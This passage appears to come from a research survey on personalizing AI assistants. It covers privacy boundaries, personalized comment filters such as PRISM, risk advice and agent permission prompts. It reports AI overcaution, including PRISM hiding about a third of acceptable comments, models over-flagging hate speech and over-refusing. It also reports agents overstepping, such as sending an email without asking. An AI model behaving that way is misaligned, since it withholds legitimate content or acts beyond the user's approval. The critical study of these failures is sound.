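Each participant in *It's My Agent, Not Me* judged the messages in one role throughout, as the sender, the recipient or the subject (the person the information is about). About half read that the sender's AI assistant was writing and sending the message automatically.

Delegation to an AI made people more sensitive to identifiability, but not significantly less willing to accept disclosure overall. Recipients accepted fully identifiable messages about the sender 28 to 30 percentage points less often when an AI sent them, and fully identifiable messages about someone else 13 to 15 points less often. Senders sharing their own information were also about 24 points less willing to let the assistant identify them, except in the most detailed version, where the change was not significant. But recipients were about 15 points more willing to accept detailed news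 about a third person from an AI if it did not identify that person.

This is a problem for any assistant that learns from its user's old messages. Ingrid may have told colleagues about her illness in her own name many times, but she wrote those messages herself and chose when to send them. An assistant that learned from them would probably overestimate how freely it may identify her. Guo and colleagues therefore advise against deciding what to disclose solely from a user profile, past sharing or passive observation. They suggest asking the user again when the assistant takes over more of the communication.

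Their results are also evidence against sorting users by general attitude. People who scored high on a questionnaire about their need for privacy were less accepting mainly of messages that identified someone, and were not significantly less accepting overall. When the information was about another person, those well above the average score accepted about 15% of fully identifiable messages, compared with about 25% for those well below it. Both groups accepted just over 70% of the messages that identified nobody. Labeling a user "very private" would therefore make an assistant too cautious about messages that identify nobody.

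All of these judgments concern imagined situations, and participants made them in a single session, so their real choices may differ.

### When the secret belongs to a friend

Matching the user's own decision, the standard used so far, can be the wrong target, as one prediction error in *CIDER* shows. A participant played a coach who tells a close friend about an athlete's medical problem, although the friend has nothing to do with the athlete's care or the team. The participant was comfortable with all nine versions. GPT-5.4 predicted nine refusals, on the grounds that this user was usually stricter where someone had a professional duty of confidentiality. All nine predictions were wrong, but an assistant that acted on them would have protected the athlete.

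Guo and colleagues argue that an agent's user should not have sole authority over another person's information, especially when the stakes are high. This might rarely matter, because in their scenarios about other people's information, the subjects were on average no stricter than the senders, either overall or about identifiability. If Paul's friend would draw the line roughly where Paul does, his assistant could apply his boundary to information about her divorce.

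But the averages hide individual differences. Different participants played the subjects and the senders, so the study never compared a real sender with the friend whose news it was. Two people in the same role agreed so little that Paul's answer is probably a poor guide to his friend's. They also have different interests, since Paul benefits if the story makes good conversation, while his friend bears the consequences if it reaches her employer.

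The assistant could send only a version that both would accept. If their answers were unrelated and followed the average rates, both would accept the vaguest version about 54% of the time and the most revealing one about 9%. This rule would block most gossip that names people but could still let Paul explain that he is busy helping a friend through a hard time.

Paul's assistant has no judgments from his friend, so it remains in the cold start with her, however long it has worked for Paul. If her message includes a condition, such as a request to tell nobody, the assistant should keep that condition attached to the news. Otherwise it has to rely on what most people in her position would accept, or suggest that Paul ask her. A reasonable policy is to let Paul's boundary make the assistant stricter than the norm about her information, but to require some sign from her before it becomes looser.

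This policy would be unworkable without exceptions. People constantly mention each other in harmless ways, and few users would want an assistant that asks a colleague's permission before writing that she is running late. Sometimes information must also be shared for the subject's own good, as when a paramedic needs to know what Paul's friend has taken. The policy fits best when sharing the information could harm the subject and the recipient does not need it to help her.

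Leaving out her name may not be enough either, because the recipient may already know enough to identify her. A message about "a friend of mine" reveals little to a stranger, but if Paul has only one friend who is getting divorced, everyone who knows them both will recognize her. The scenario about Emily has the same problem, because the recipient is a mutual friend. The assistant would have to consider what the recipient knows, and it would not learn to do that from Paul's past decisions about his own information.

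An assistant must notice that other people are involved before it can protect them. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests this by asking models who besides the main subject would be affected by a disclosure, what it would reveal about them, and whether they jointly own the information. In one example, Jane, a social worker, shares a collage of group photos and a group chat. Llama 3.1 70B correctly listed her five clients as people whose information was also involved and answered that the material did not belong to Jane alone.

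An assistant can more easily recognize what someone considers private when asked directly than act on it during a task. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) found that models both overshared and refused too much even when the prompt contained the user's own privacy policy. A friend's unstated wishes probably influence models even less.

The conflict becomes sharper when several people share one assistant. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) studies an agent in a virtual world that holds profiles of two people who are both present, one of whom asks about the other. The agent can know whose information it is using and still reveal something that person never mentioned in the conversation. In a shared household, Ingrid's sister might ask why Ingrid has been so tired lately. The assistant may know the answer from Ingrid's medical appointments, but both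 women are its users, so it cannot decide what to do just by following "the user's boundary". The sister's own willingness to discuss health should count for little, because the information is Ingrid's, and the assistant can suggest that the sister ask Ingrid.

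## Whether a few labels can teach what one user finds offensive

The simplest description of what someone finds offensive is a single number for how readily they take offense. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, estimated such a number for 11,143 people in the United States. Each person read 26 social media comments and answered ten questions about each one, such as how insulting it was and whether it called for violence. The model behind the estimates is

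log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side compares the probability that a person gives answer k with the probability that they give the next milder answer. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme a comment must be to score highly on that question, and τₖ is the extra step needed to reach answer k. The remaining term, α, is the person's severity, a confusing name because people with a higher α are less likely to call a given comment hateful.

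These differences can be large. Among 100 people whom later researchers selected from this data, the strictest group averaged −1.32 and the most lenient group averaged 1.28. That gap of 2.6 multiplies the odds of choosing the harsher of two neighboring answers by about 13 (e^2.6). If a very lenient person had a 10% chance of choosing the harsher answer, a very strict person would have about a 60% chance.

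Kennedy and colleagues argue that two such people ought to disagree, and that what matters is whether each interprets the questions consistently. But a single severity score also assumes that everyone ranks comments in the same order. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of 23 disabled social media users, one man found patronizing comments worse than open hate because he could block people who hated him but felt he had to educate those who patronized him. Another participant answered patronizing comments with a joke but felt unsafe when strangers made sexual remarks about her disability, so no single intensity setting would suit them both.

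### A threshold for each kind of offense

Gajewska and colleagues built PRISM, a filter for social media comments that is unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name. It gives each user a separate threshold for each of ten dimensions, such as insult, humiliation, dehumanization and violence, so a user can be strict about violence and relaxed about insults. Every threshold starts at the population median.

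Several AI agents judge each new comment. All of them are the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, with different instructions. A manager agent picks one to three specialists from a "sociologist", a "linguist" and a "psychologist", and describes this user's sensitivity to them, putting the numbers into words. For example, a threshold below 0.15 becomes "extremely sensitive". The specialists score the comment's severity. If they disagree, the manager can call on another agent that answers as the user would, and a final agent decides whether to hide the comment.

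The user teaches PRISM by flagging comments or leaving them alone. After a flag, PRISM lowers the user's threshold on every dimension where the comment's severity was below it:

rate = 0.1 + 0.2 × (1 − confidence)

new threshold = (1 − rate) × old threshold + rate × severity

Confidence is the number of comments the user has rated divided by 100, capped at 1. Suppose Ingrid's insult threshold is 0.6, and she flags a comment with an insult severity of 0.4. This is her tenth rating, so confidence is 0.10 and the rate is 0.28. Her new insult threshold is 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.4, or 0.544, so PRISM will now hide slightly milder insults from her.

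If the user leaves a comment alone, PRISM raises her threshold only on dimensions where the comment's severity exceeded that threshold by more than 0.1. PRISM applies no such margin when she flags a comment, so it becomes stricter more easily than it becomes more lenient.

### How a flag can move the wrong threshold

Suppose Ingrid's tenth rating is instead a flag on a very insulting comment that contains almost no violence. PRISM has no data on why she flagged it, and it spreads this flag, like every other, over all ten dimensions.

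| Dimension | Severity of the comment | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Violence | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.388 |

The insult threshold doesn't change, because the comment was already above it. The violence threshold drops, although violence had nothing to do with her flag. With a milder insult, at a severity of 0.5, the insult threshold would fall by only 0.028, while the violence threshold would still fall by 0.112. The further a comment is below a threshold, the more a flag lowers that threshold, so the thresholds for the least relevant dimensions can fall the most.

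Three such flags in a row would lower Ingrid's violence threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, and PRISM might then start hiding news about a war. She could raise the threshold again by not flagging violent comments, but only if PRISM shows them to her.

Each dimension also has a weight, meant to reflect how much it matters to the user. But PRISM calculates the weight from how widely severity varies among all the comments the user has seen, flagged or not. Two users who saw the same comments would get the same weights, even if one objected only to insults and the other only to threats. A better rule would compare the comments a user flagged with those they accepted. For Ingrid, this comparison would show that the comments she flagged were no more violent than the rest.

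The learning rate never falls below 0.1, which lets PRISM follow users whose preferences change. But a careless flag can then always move a threshold at least a tenth of the way toward the wrong value. Careless labels are common, as the retest by Abercrombie and colleagues showed.

### The test on 100 annotators

Gajewska and colleagues tested PRISM on the hate speech data described above. They chose 100 annotators, about 20 in each of five groups ranging from very strict to very lenient, and compared the filters' decisions with 1,702 of the annotators' own judgments. The table gives the macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for offensive and acceptable comments.

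| Filter | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| One shared filter for everyone | 61.8% |
| One call to the model, with the user's profile | 74.5% |
| PRISM, with all its agents | 81.5% |

About two thirds of the improvement came from the user's profile and the rest from dividing the work among agents. Women and men, and people of different ages and races, benefited about equally.

These scores are probably higher than a new user would get. The 1,702 judgments come to 17 per person, about as many as each annotator gave in total, so the test seems to have scored each profile on the same labels used to build it. The profiles also drew on detailed ratings, with separate answers for insult, violence and so on, which provide much more information than a real user's click on "hide".

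A second experiment avoided both problems. It built each profile from a person's first few labels, using the update rule, and tested it on the rest of that person's labels. PRISM beat the shared filter after two labels, and Gajewska and colleagues conclude that users benefit almost immediately. But the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. The shared filter used the average of the 100 profiles, while each personal profile started from the population median. After two labels, at least about half of a threshold's value still comes from that median. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers would need to test the median profile with no labels.

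The experiment also doesn't show how well PRISM works for someone who has used it for months. PRISM reaches full confidence at 100 labels, a number the researchers say they chose because their internal tests became stable at around that point. The annotators had given only 10 to 25 labels each, so confidence never passed 0.25.

### A third of the acceptable comments disappeared

The average scores hide a large difference between PRISM's two kinds of error.

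| The user's own judgment | PRISM hid it | PRISM showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (752 comments) | 750 | 2 |
| Acceptable (950 comments) | 311 | 639 |

PRISM missed almost nothing that users found offensive, but it hid about 33% of what they accepted. Gajewska and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that seeing harmful content usually hurts more than missing harmless content. That may be true on average, but people also differ in which of the two hurts them more. In Heung and colleagues' study, some participants feared losing touch with disabled friends, who often use words such as "cripple" about themselves. For someone whose only disabled friends are online, a filter that hides those friends' posts could do more harm than seeing an occasional insult.

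The problem would be worse in ordinary use, where offensive comments are much rarer than in this test. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, cite a common assumption that only about 1% of social media content is hate speech. If 100 of the next 10,000 comments would offend a user, then at the error rates in the table, PRISM would hide nearly all of those 100, along with more than 3,200 acceptable ones. It would probably hide fewer acceptable comments in practice, because Kennedy and colleagues deliberately collected many hateful comments and comments about identity groups, while most everyday messages are easier to recognize as harmless. But even if PRISM hid only 3% of acceptable comments, it would hide about three of them for each offensive one.

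One likely cause is that language models call things hateful more readily than people do. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave nine recent models the same ten questions and placed them on the human severity scale. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person, and their answers to the general question about hate speech contributed most to this difference. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models generally flagged comments less readily than their overall severity predicted.

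This matters for PRISM because, in the main test, the thresholds came from people and the severity scores came from a model. If a user would rate a remark at 0.5 but the model rates it at 0.7, PRISM may hide it even though the user's threshold is 0.6. The mismatch should shrink in daily use, because PRISM would adjust its thresholds using the model's scores. A more capable model might also help. Sachdeva and Boudol found that, across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52.

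But moving a threshold cannot correct every bias in the scores. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their general severity predicted, and they were generally less likely to do so for comments about gay people. A user who objects equally to hate against either group would need a different threshold for each, but PRISM has only one threshold per dimension.

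### The comparison with BERTweet

Gajewska and colleagues also compare PRISM with BERTweet, a language model that was trained on 850 million tweets and does not adapt to individual users. PRISM scored 81.5% and BERTweet 80.5%, but the scores are not directly comparable, so the gap doesn't show that personalization helps. PRISM's score measures how well it matched each annotator's own judgments, including those of annotators chosen for being unusually strict or lenient. BERTweet's score comes from Antypas and Camacho-Collados, who tested it against one shared label per tweet.

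The 80.5% also comes from a weaker version of BERTweet, which Gajewska and colleagues trained on 5,290 tweets from a mixture of datasets. BERTweet scored 87.7% when they trained it on all 58,213 of their tweets, and 89.3% when they trained it only on tweets from the dataset used in this comparison. They chose the weaker version as a benchmark for how well a filter generalizes.

Even a score of 89.3% would not show that BERTweet serves individual users better than PRISM, because that score would probably fall when measured against individuals' own judgments, as the score of a perfect majority classifier did when Gordon and colleagues examined one. A fair test would score BERTweet on the same 1,702 judgments.

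### One example or one definition

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) reports that a single example or definition can personalize a filter, so an assistant may not need even a few labels. The study used in-context learning with a small open Llama model. The prompt contained up to 128 shared examples of what to block and what to allow, drawn from spam and film reviews, plus up to eight examples that represented one user's wishes.

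In the first experiment, the simulated user wanted to block toxic comments, a category missing from the shared examples. With enough shared examples, the filter blocked over 98% of toxic comments before the user had provided an example. The user's example mattered mainly when there were few shared ones.

The second experiment was harder because the user wanted to see toxic comments that the model would normally block, so the user's own examples had to outweigh a strong prior, as Ingrid's did in the Bayesian example. One or two were enough when the prompt contained few shared examples, but their effect weakened as the number of shared examples grew. Four or more worked much more reliably. Stating in the prompt that toxic comments were acceptable also helped, and with that statement and eight of the user's examples, the filter let through about 99% of toxic comments.

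The simulated users made the task easier because each one accepted or rejected an entire category, so a single sentence could fully describe what they wanted. Real users often accept some posts in a category and reject others. When Zhang and colleagues labeled 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon, 980 fit two or more categories. One post that swore in praise of a television show was labeled both harmless and toxic. A user who enjoys such posts but dislikes insults cannot get what they want by switching "toxic" on or off.

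The evidence from real people is more modest. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning entry in a contest to predict individual people's labels. One task was to predict whether each of 506 people would call a short online exchange ironic. Always guessing the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time. The winning system was wrong 30.5% of the time with one example of the person's own labels, and 28.9% with about 16. On a second task, predicting how sarcastic each person would rate a reply, about 29 examples cut the average error by 16% compared with one example. Irony and sarcasm differ from offense, but people also disagree about them, and in both tasks the system still had much to learn after one example.

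### People whose judgments models miss

An assistant needs more labels from users whose judgments differ more from its model's initial predictions. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) looked for the people whose judgments models fail to reproduce. They had four small open models label comments from four datasets and examined the cases where a model gave a label that no human annotator had given. The larger of the four models were more confident in these cases than the smaller ones. An assistant that asks the user only when its model is unsure would therefore miss some of its worst mistakes.

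The researchers used these cases to build a profile of each model, which they call the ghost annotator, and ranked human annotators by how closely they resembled it. If a model were equally close to every group, 25% of each group would be in the closest quarter. With profiles built on three of the datasets, the closest quarter included 21 to 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and 28 to 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The African men were the largest group of annotators, so the gap was not caused by a shortage of them.

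Lai and colleagues suspect that the text used to train all four models underrepresents African views of what is offensive. Their evidence is limited, because all the information about age, gender and region came from the fourth dataset, and the pattern differed between models when they built the models' profiles on that dataset. The method also reduces each annotator to three numbers, which may partly explain why such different models gave nearly identical results.

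Even if demographic groups judge texts differently, the gap is too small to reveal much about any one person. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict individuals' judgments of texts. They found that adding gender, age, race and education did not help much, while training on a person's own labels helped considerably more.

### Who does the work of staying safe

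If a user's own labels are the best evidence, the people who receive the most abuse will have the most labeling to do. Gajewska and colleagues raise this objection to their own system, noting that a personal filter may shift the work of safety from the platform to the people under attack, who are often already exhausted. If the 100 comments needed for full confidence had the same mix as those in the test, the user would find about 44 of them offensive.

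Interviews support the objection. One woman told Heung and colleagues that she was constantly adding new versions of the same ableist phrases to her word filter. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver and colleagues, 2023), some people refused to do such work. One participant used social media to relax on her lunch break and did not want to spend that time configuring it without pay.

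Gajewska and colleagues reply with two proposals. The first is that the platform should keep the main responsibility for safety. It would hide severe abuse unless a user opted out, and use personal profiles only to decide cases that depend heavily on context. Most people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed also expected platforms to remove the worst content, partly because children and less technical users may never set up a filter.

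This works only if the platform recognizes the abuse. Participants in the study by Heung and colleagues complained that platforms delete other kinds of hate but leave ableist comments up, and one blamed moderators who share the same prejudices. Where that happens, disabled users would still have to do the work the platform was supposed to do.

The second proposal is to let users subscribe to profiles made by civil society groups they trust, so that they don't have to read abuse to train a filter. There may be demand for this, since many of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed distrusted the platforms, and some preferred tools from universities or nonprofits. But a group's profile is still a shared default. Many disabled people object to the term "hearing impaired", for example, while others use it to describe themselves. A subscription would work best as a starting point in place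 of the population median. Users would then correct only the cases where they disagree with the group.

Neither proposal changes what other people see. If PRISM hides a comment from the person it attacks, everyone else can still read it, share it and join in. Several disabled users therefore wanted platforms to apply such filters for everyone. Some also wanted to know about death threats so that they could protect themselves or call the police.

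An assistant that filters a private inbox avoids the first of these problems, because nobody else reads the messages, but it could still hide a threat from the user. If a user asks not to see abusive mail, the assistant should tell them when a message contains a credible threat, even if it does not show them the words.

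## Whether risk depends on the user's judgment or the user's situation

A user can hardly be mistaken when she says that a joke offends her or that she doesn't consider her phone number private. But she may well be wrong when she says that a three-day fast isn't risky. If she takes insulin, going without food could make her blood sugar dangerously low, whatever she means by "risky".

Whether something is too risky for a user depends partly on their situation, which determines how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also depends on their tolerance, which is how much chance of harm they will accept for a benefit. In Weber and Hsee's terms, facts can show that someone's perceived risk (R) is too low, but not that their dislike of risk (b) is too low. Perceived risk is also partly a matter of judgment, since investors can reasonably give different weights to the spread of outcomes and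 the worst loss.

Within the fixed limits on dangerous requests, an assistant has reason to correct a user's mistakes about their situation and to defer to the user on how much risk to accept.

### One investment and four users

Suppose an investment has a one-in-four chance of losing half its value within a year, and otherwise gains 30%. Its average return is 10%. Four users ask their assistants about putting $8,000 into it. Two have another $80,000 in savings. The other two have only the $8,000 and must pay a $6,000 tax bill at the end of the year, so a loss would leave them $2,000 short.

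| | Accepts a one-in-four chance of losing half | Does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Has $80,000 in other savings | State the odds, then help with the investment | Suggest something steadier |
| Needs $6,000 for the tax bill | Point out the possible shortfall first, and suggest investing only $2,000 | Advise against it and explain why |

The cautious user with large savings could afford the loss. The assistant can mention once that a steadier choice will probably earn less, but it has no reason to keep pressing. For the cautious user with the tax bill, situation and tolerance both favor the steadier choice.

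The difficult case is the bold user with the tax bill. If he has forgotten the bill, the assistant can learn little about his tolerance for risk from his "yes", because he doesn't know what he is accepting. The assistant should first remind him of the bill. He may reply that his brother will lend him the $2,000, which would change the situation. If he instead accepts the chance of paying late, the decision is his, like the winter swimmer's, unless other people depend on the money.

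An assistant that stored a single risk level for each user could easily give this man and the cautious saver the same medium score, even though one needs a warning about a bill and the other needs to be left alone. Seeing more of the man's past decisions would not help much, because they might show that he likes to gamble but not that he owes $6,000.

### The same advice for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much a user's situation matters. They define user welfare safety as how safe a model's advice is for a person who acts on it, given their circumstances and vulnerabilities. The harm can be financial, psychological or physical.

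The study tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 48 questions about health and money, which were based on Reddit posts and contained no personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and described each one by 14 factors such as income, debt, health and family. OpenAI's o3 model then rated every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a client profile and once for a particular client. The table gives the range of average scores across the three models.

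| Topic | Without a profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |

For the most vulnerable clients, the same answers fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe".

The instructions to the judge may account for up to half of that drop. They let the judge score advice one point lower than its other rules suggested for highly vulnerable users, and one point higher for users with strong resources. This one-point adjustment could explain the whole rise for low-vulnerability users. No human experts checked the judge's scores, and no real users rated the advice. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

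In one case, a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia asks how to lose weight without a gym. The model tells her to weigh herself once or twice a week, measure her waist and eat less, and mentions eating disorders only in its last line. Her case also shows why an assistant should limit how far it defers to a user's tolerance for risk, because her willingness to accept the risks of losing weight may be a symptom of the illness.

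The other client earns $18,000 a year, has $3,500 of credit card debt and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The model first advises him to put all of it in a savings account while he thinks. Kempermann and colleagues call this damaging, since the card charges over 20% and the account pays about 4%. On $3,500, the difference is roughly $47 a month. But the model then advises him to pay off expensive debt, so the harm depends on how long he waits before doing that.

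### Does it help if users describe themselves?

Real users often mention their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues also added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose these facts using one of two rankings of the 14 factors. For each theme, ten professionals ranked the factors by how much they matter for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

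With the five facts that professionals considered most relevant, the gap between the two judgments for highly vulnerable clients shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 for money, and from a little over 2 points to 1.3–1.4 for health. The score for the particular client rose from about 3 to nearly 4, so the advice seemed to improve. But the gap may also have narrowed partly because the judge without a profile could presumably read the added facts in the question, which would have made it better informed too.

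The facts that users said they would mention worked about as well as the ones professionals chose. On average, the two lists shared 4.5 of their top five factors for health and 3.75 for money. People seem to know which facts matter, though saying they would mention a debt is easier than doing so. The professionals agreed strongly about which facts mattered for advice on debt but hardly at all for advice on drinking and other risky habits. It would therefore be harder to decide what an assistant should check before answering a question about alcohol.

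### Safeguards that use a profile

A user's long history of conversations with an assistant may already include the insulin or the tax bill. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail, a system that checks what an agent does and says, that uses this kind of information. One model reads the chat history and fills in a profile covering health, money, personality and current mood, with a confidence score for each entry. A second model scores the user's request for risk from 0 to 100 and writes rules for this user, such as a limit on what a tool may do. Other components then check the agent's plan, its use of tools, its reply and what it stores in memory.

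Formally, the risk of an action *a* is a weighted sum over several kinds of harm, such as leaking sensitive data:

R(a | U, C) = Σ w_d × r_d(a | U, C)

U is the user's profile, which includes both their situation and their risk tolerance, and C is the history of the interaction. One example in the paper is a headache remedy that is harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone on blood thinners. In another, an agent gradually leads an impulsive user into a trade that exceeds his risk tolerance. Both kinds of fact enter the same sum, so the assistant can't tell from the score alone whether the user needs a correction or has made a choice it should respect.

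The users in the test were fictional. Wu and colleagues wrote 132 cases by hand, each with a request, a profile and a decision to allow or refuse. GPT-4o expanded these to about 2,900 and wrote a chat history to match each profile. Four AI safety researchers checked 200 of the cases and rated 172 of the decisions high quality and the rest medium.

PSG-Agent made the right decision in 79.7% of cases, compared with 61.7% for GPT-4o given only the request and the chat history. It caught 61.6% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 24.6% for GPT-4o. Of PSG-Agent's refusals, 94% were correct.

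The system identified users' situations much more accurately than traits close to tolerance. It extracted health and psychological conditions correctly 89% of the time, but personality and emotional state only 61% of the time. GPT-4o had written the histories to reveal these traits, so they would probably be harder to extract from real conversations.

An assistant that can only allow or refuse a request also handles a user's risk tolerance badly. The bold investor needed to hear about the shortfall and then decide for himself. PSG-Agent can allow a request with safeguards, but the main test scored only whether it allowed or refused.

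### Sensitivities inferred from a film request

A trauma trigger is harder to classify than a tax bill, because how badly a scene affects someone is a fact about that person, but one the person usually knows better than anyone else. In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to respect such sensitivities when recommending films and games.

They started with real requests from Reddit. A language model assigned each film request one of 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore or to scenes of self-harm, and the researchers inserted a ready-made sentence stating it. To score a film, they rated its sex, violence, profanity, drug use and frightening scenes from 0 to 3, using a parents' guide, and weighted these ratings by their relevance to the sensitivity:

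risk = Σ(weight × severity) / (3 × Σ weight)

For users who avoid gore, violence has a weight of 1 and frightening scenes a weight of 0.3. A film that scores 2 on both has a risk of 2.6/3.9, or 0.67, just above the cutoff of 0.66, so it counts as unsafe. If its frightening scenes scored only 1, the risk would be 0.59 and the film would pass. A separate list of specific triggers, such as the death of a dog, can rule out a film regardless of its risk score.

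Sensitivity varies by user, but the cutoff is the same for everyone, so two users who dislike gore get the same limit even if a little blood bothers one and only mutilation bothers the other.

About 35% of GPT-5.2's top five film suggestions broke the stated limits, compared with 1.2% for the best-performing trained model. That model was nearly as good as GPT-5.2 at finding films that Reddit users had recommended. Training and testing used the same scoring rules, which favors the trained models. Annotators also checked 150 cases and found violations in fewer than 0.5% of suggestions from two of the models, but the annotators were not the people who had asked for the films.

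In a separate check of 50 cases, annotators thought the assigned sensitivity fitted the user 93.3% of the time. But one of the paper's examples is doubtful. A user who had just watched *Manchester by the Sea*, a film about grief, asked for more powerful films and said they need not be dark. The model labeled this user as sensitive about portrayals of mental health, and the system added a request for positive portrayals. Nothing in the original message suggests the user wanted this. A system that acted on the label could withhold the kind of film the user had asked for.

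### Which actions people want to approve

An agent that spends money, sends messages or deletes files takes risks on the user's behalf, so it needs to know which risks the user will accept without being asked first. The usual approach is to apply the same default to every user. *Magentic-UI* (2025), for example, has a model require approval for any action that is irreversible or potentially harmful, and for any action it is unsure about.

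People do agree that an agent should ask before some actions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used a real agent for five tasks and rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted it to ask first. Sending an email to a professor averaged 4.65, with little variation. Ratings for the other four tasks averaged 2.40 to 2.85 and varied much more, with standard deviations of about 1.3 to 1.5. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, although they had told it to send one.

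Checking which file to submit for a grade had the highest stakes of the five tasks but the lowest score. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people care most about actions that they can't undo and that others can see. But the agent only identified the file and left the student to submit it, so the two tasks differed in more than their stakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also found, in interviews with software practitioners, that people care whether they can undo an action.

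Users can agree on a general rule but disagree about particular cases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 35 people without software backgrounds to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

| Kind of action | People who chose "ask" (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Spending money | 31 |
| Sending or publishing | 31 |
| Deleting something | 29 |
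| Accessing private information | 23 |

For private information, ten of the others chose "never" and two chose "allow".

These people seem to agree on "ask", which only postpones the decision. Another 34 people approved or refused every action in a simulated day, including seven actions that went beyond what they had asked for. About 35% approved $12 of travel insurance, and the same share let the agent read their private messages. At that rate, two people chosen at random would disagree almost half the time. There was more agreement about a call to the airport, which 88% approved, and a public post about the trip, which 21% approved.

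Some of this disagreement may reflect users' situations, since a $25 lounge pass matters more to a user with $50 in the bank. Users' judgments can also change. Yan found 56 cases in which a rule-writer had said "never" to an example and the agent later asked about a matching action, and the rule-writer approved the action in 24 of them. No real money or data was at stake, which may have made approval easier.

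Users who often approve an agent's actions don't necessarily have a high tolerance for risk. They may be tired of answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 reports about agents and users' files, users had let the agent act without prompts. The alternative was often to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

### When a guess about tolerance becomes a stereotype

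If a user hasn't stated a risk tolerance, the model has to assume one. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that each model has its own default. Llama tended toward low risk, GPT was moderately aggressive, and Gemini was moderately risky and very consistent. All of them shifted when given a description of the investor's age, wealth and experience.

Some of these shifts are reasonable because the trait changes how a loss would affect the user. A 64-year-old about to retire has less time to recover from a crash than a 30-year-old, and someone with little wealth may need the money for rent. Gender has no such direct effect. Yet *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that adding a label such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical prompts changed the model's advice, while labels for race made almost no difference. In India, *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB)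 Dataset* (2026) found that models often gave men longer plans focused more on investment, and gave women shorter plans built around saving, budgeting and low-risk steps.

A defender could reply that women are on average more cautious investors, and that an assistant in a cold start should use whatever evidence it has. Suppose 60% of men and 45% of women would accept a certain investment, and an assistant has equal numbers of each. Suggesting the investment to everyone would match the wishes of 52.5% of users, while suggesting it only to men would match 57.5%. The second policy is five percentage points more accurate, but it withholds the option from the 45% of women who would have wanted it and still misjudges 40% of the men.

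An assistant can judge whether a trait matters by asking if it changes what would happen to this user if things went wrong. Kidney disease does for a decision about a painkiller, and age often does for one about a pension. Even then, the trait is mainly a reason to check the user's circumstances, since a 64-year-old may have a generous pension and not need the money. If a trait predicts only how similar people tend to feel about risk, the assistant should give it little weight next to anything the user has said or done.

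The same test applies to judgments of vulnerability. *Safe for Whom?* included ethnicity and religion in its user profiles and instructed the judge to consider what extra vulnerabilities a user's identity might bring. Professionals did not rank either factor among the five most relevant for any theme. A judge with those instructions could mark advice as unsafe for someone because of their identity, even if their income, debts and health gave no reason for concern.

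A wrong guess about a user's risk tolerance can also reinforce itself. If an assistant wrongly assumes a woman is cautious and shows her only savings accounts, she will choose one, and the assistant will record another cautious decision. The assistant should count a choice as evidence of her tolerance only if she could see the riskier option and understood how much she could lose.

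## Whether to ask users for their boundaries or infer them

An assistant can infer a user's boundaries from old messages and past choices, or it can ask. Inference takes no effort from the user, but the user may never find out what the assistant has concluded. Asking gives the user a say, but it assumes that the boundary already exists. A user who knows she wants her phone number kept private may never have thought about whether a photograph of her kitchen is private, and asking about it could lead her to set a boundary she didn't have before.

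Silent inference can also take decisions away from the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines how a model's stored beliefs about a user affect its answers to 20 questions involving a personal choice. When the memory held only neutral facts, at most 3% of answers told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. Such answers appeared when the memory suggested that the user liked brevity, and most often when it contained a preference the researchers had planted. Because the belief was stored in the model's memory, the user could not see why the model had made the choice.

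### Letting a model write the questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, describe elicitation as an attempt to keep this sum low:

α × effort + β × disagreement

Effort is the time and thought the user spends, and disagreement is how far the model's decisions differ from the user's own. The weights α and β set how much each matters. Silent inference requires no effort from the user but leaves any remaining disagreement uncorrected.

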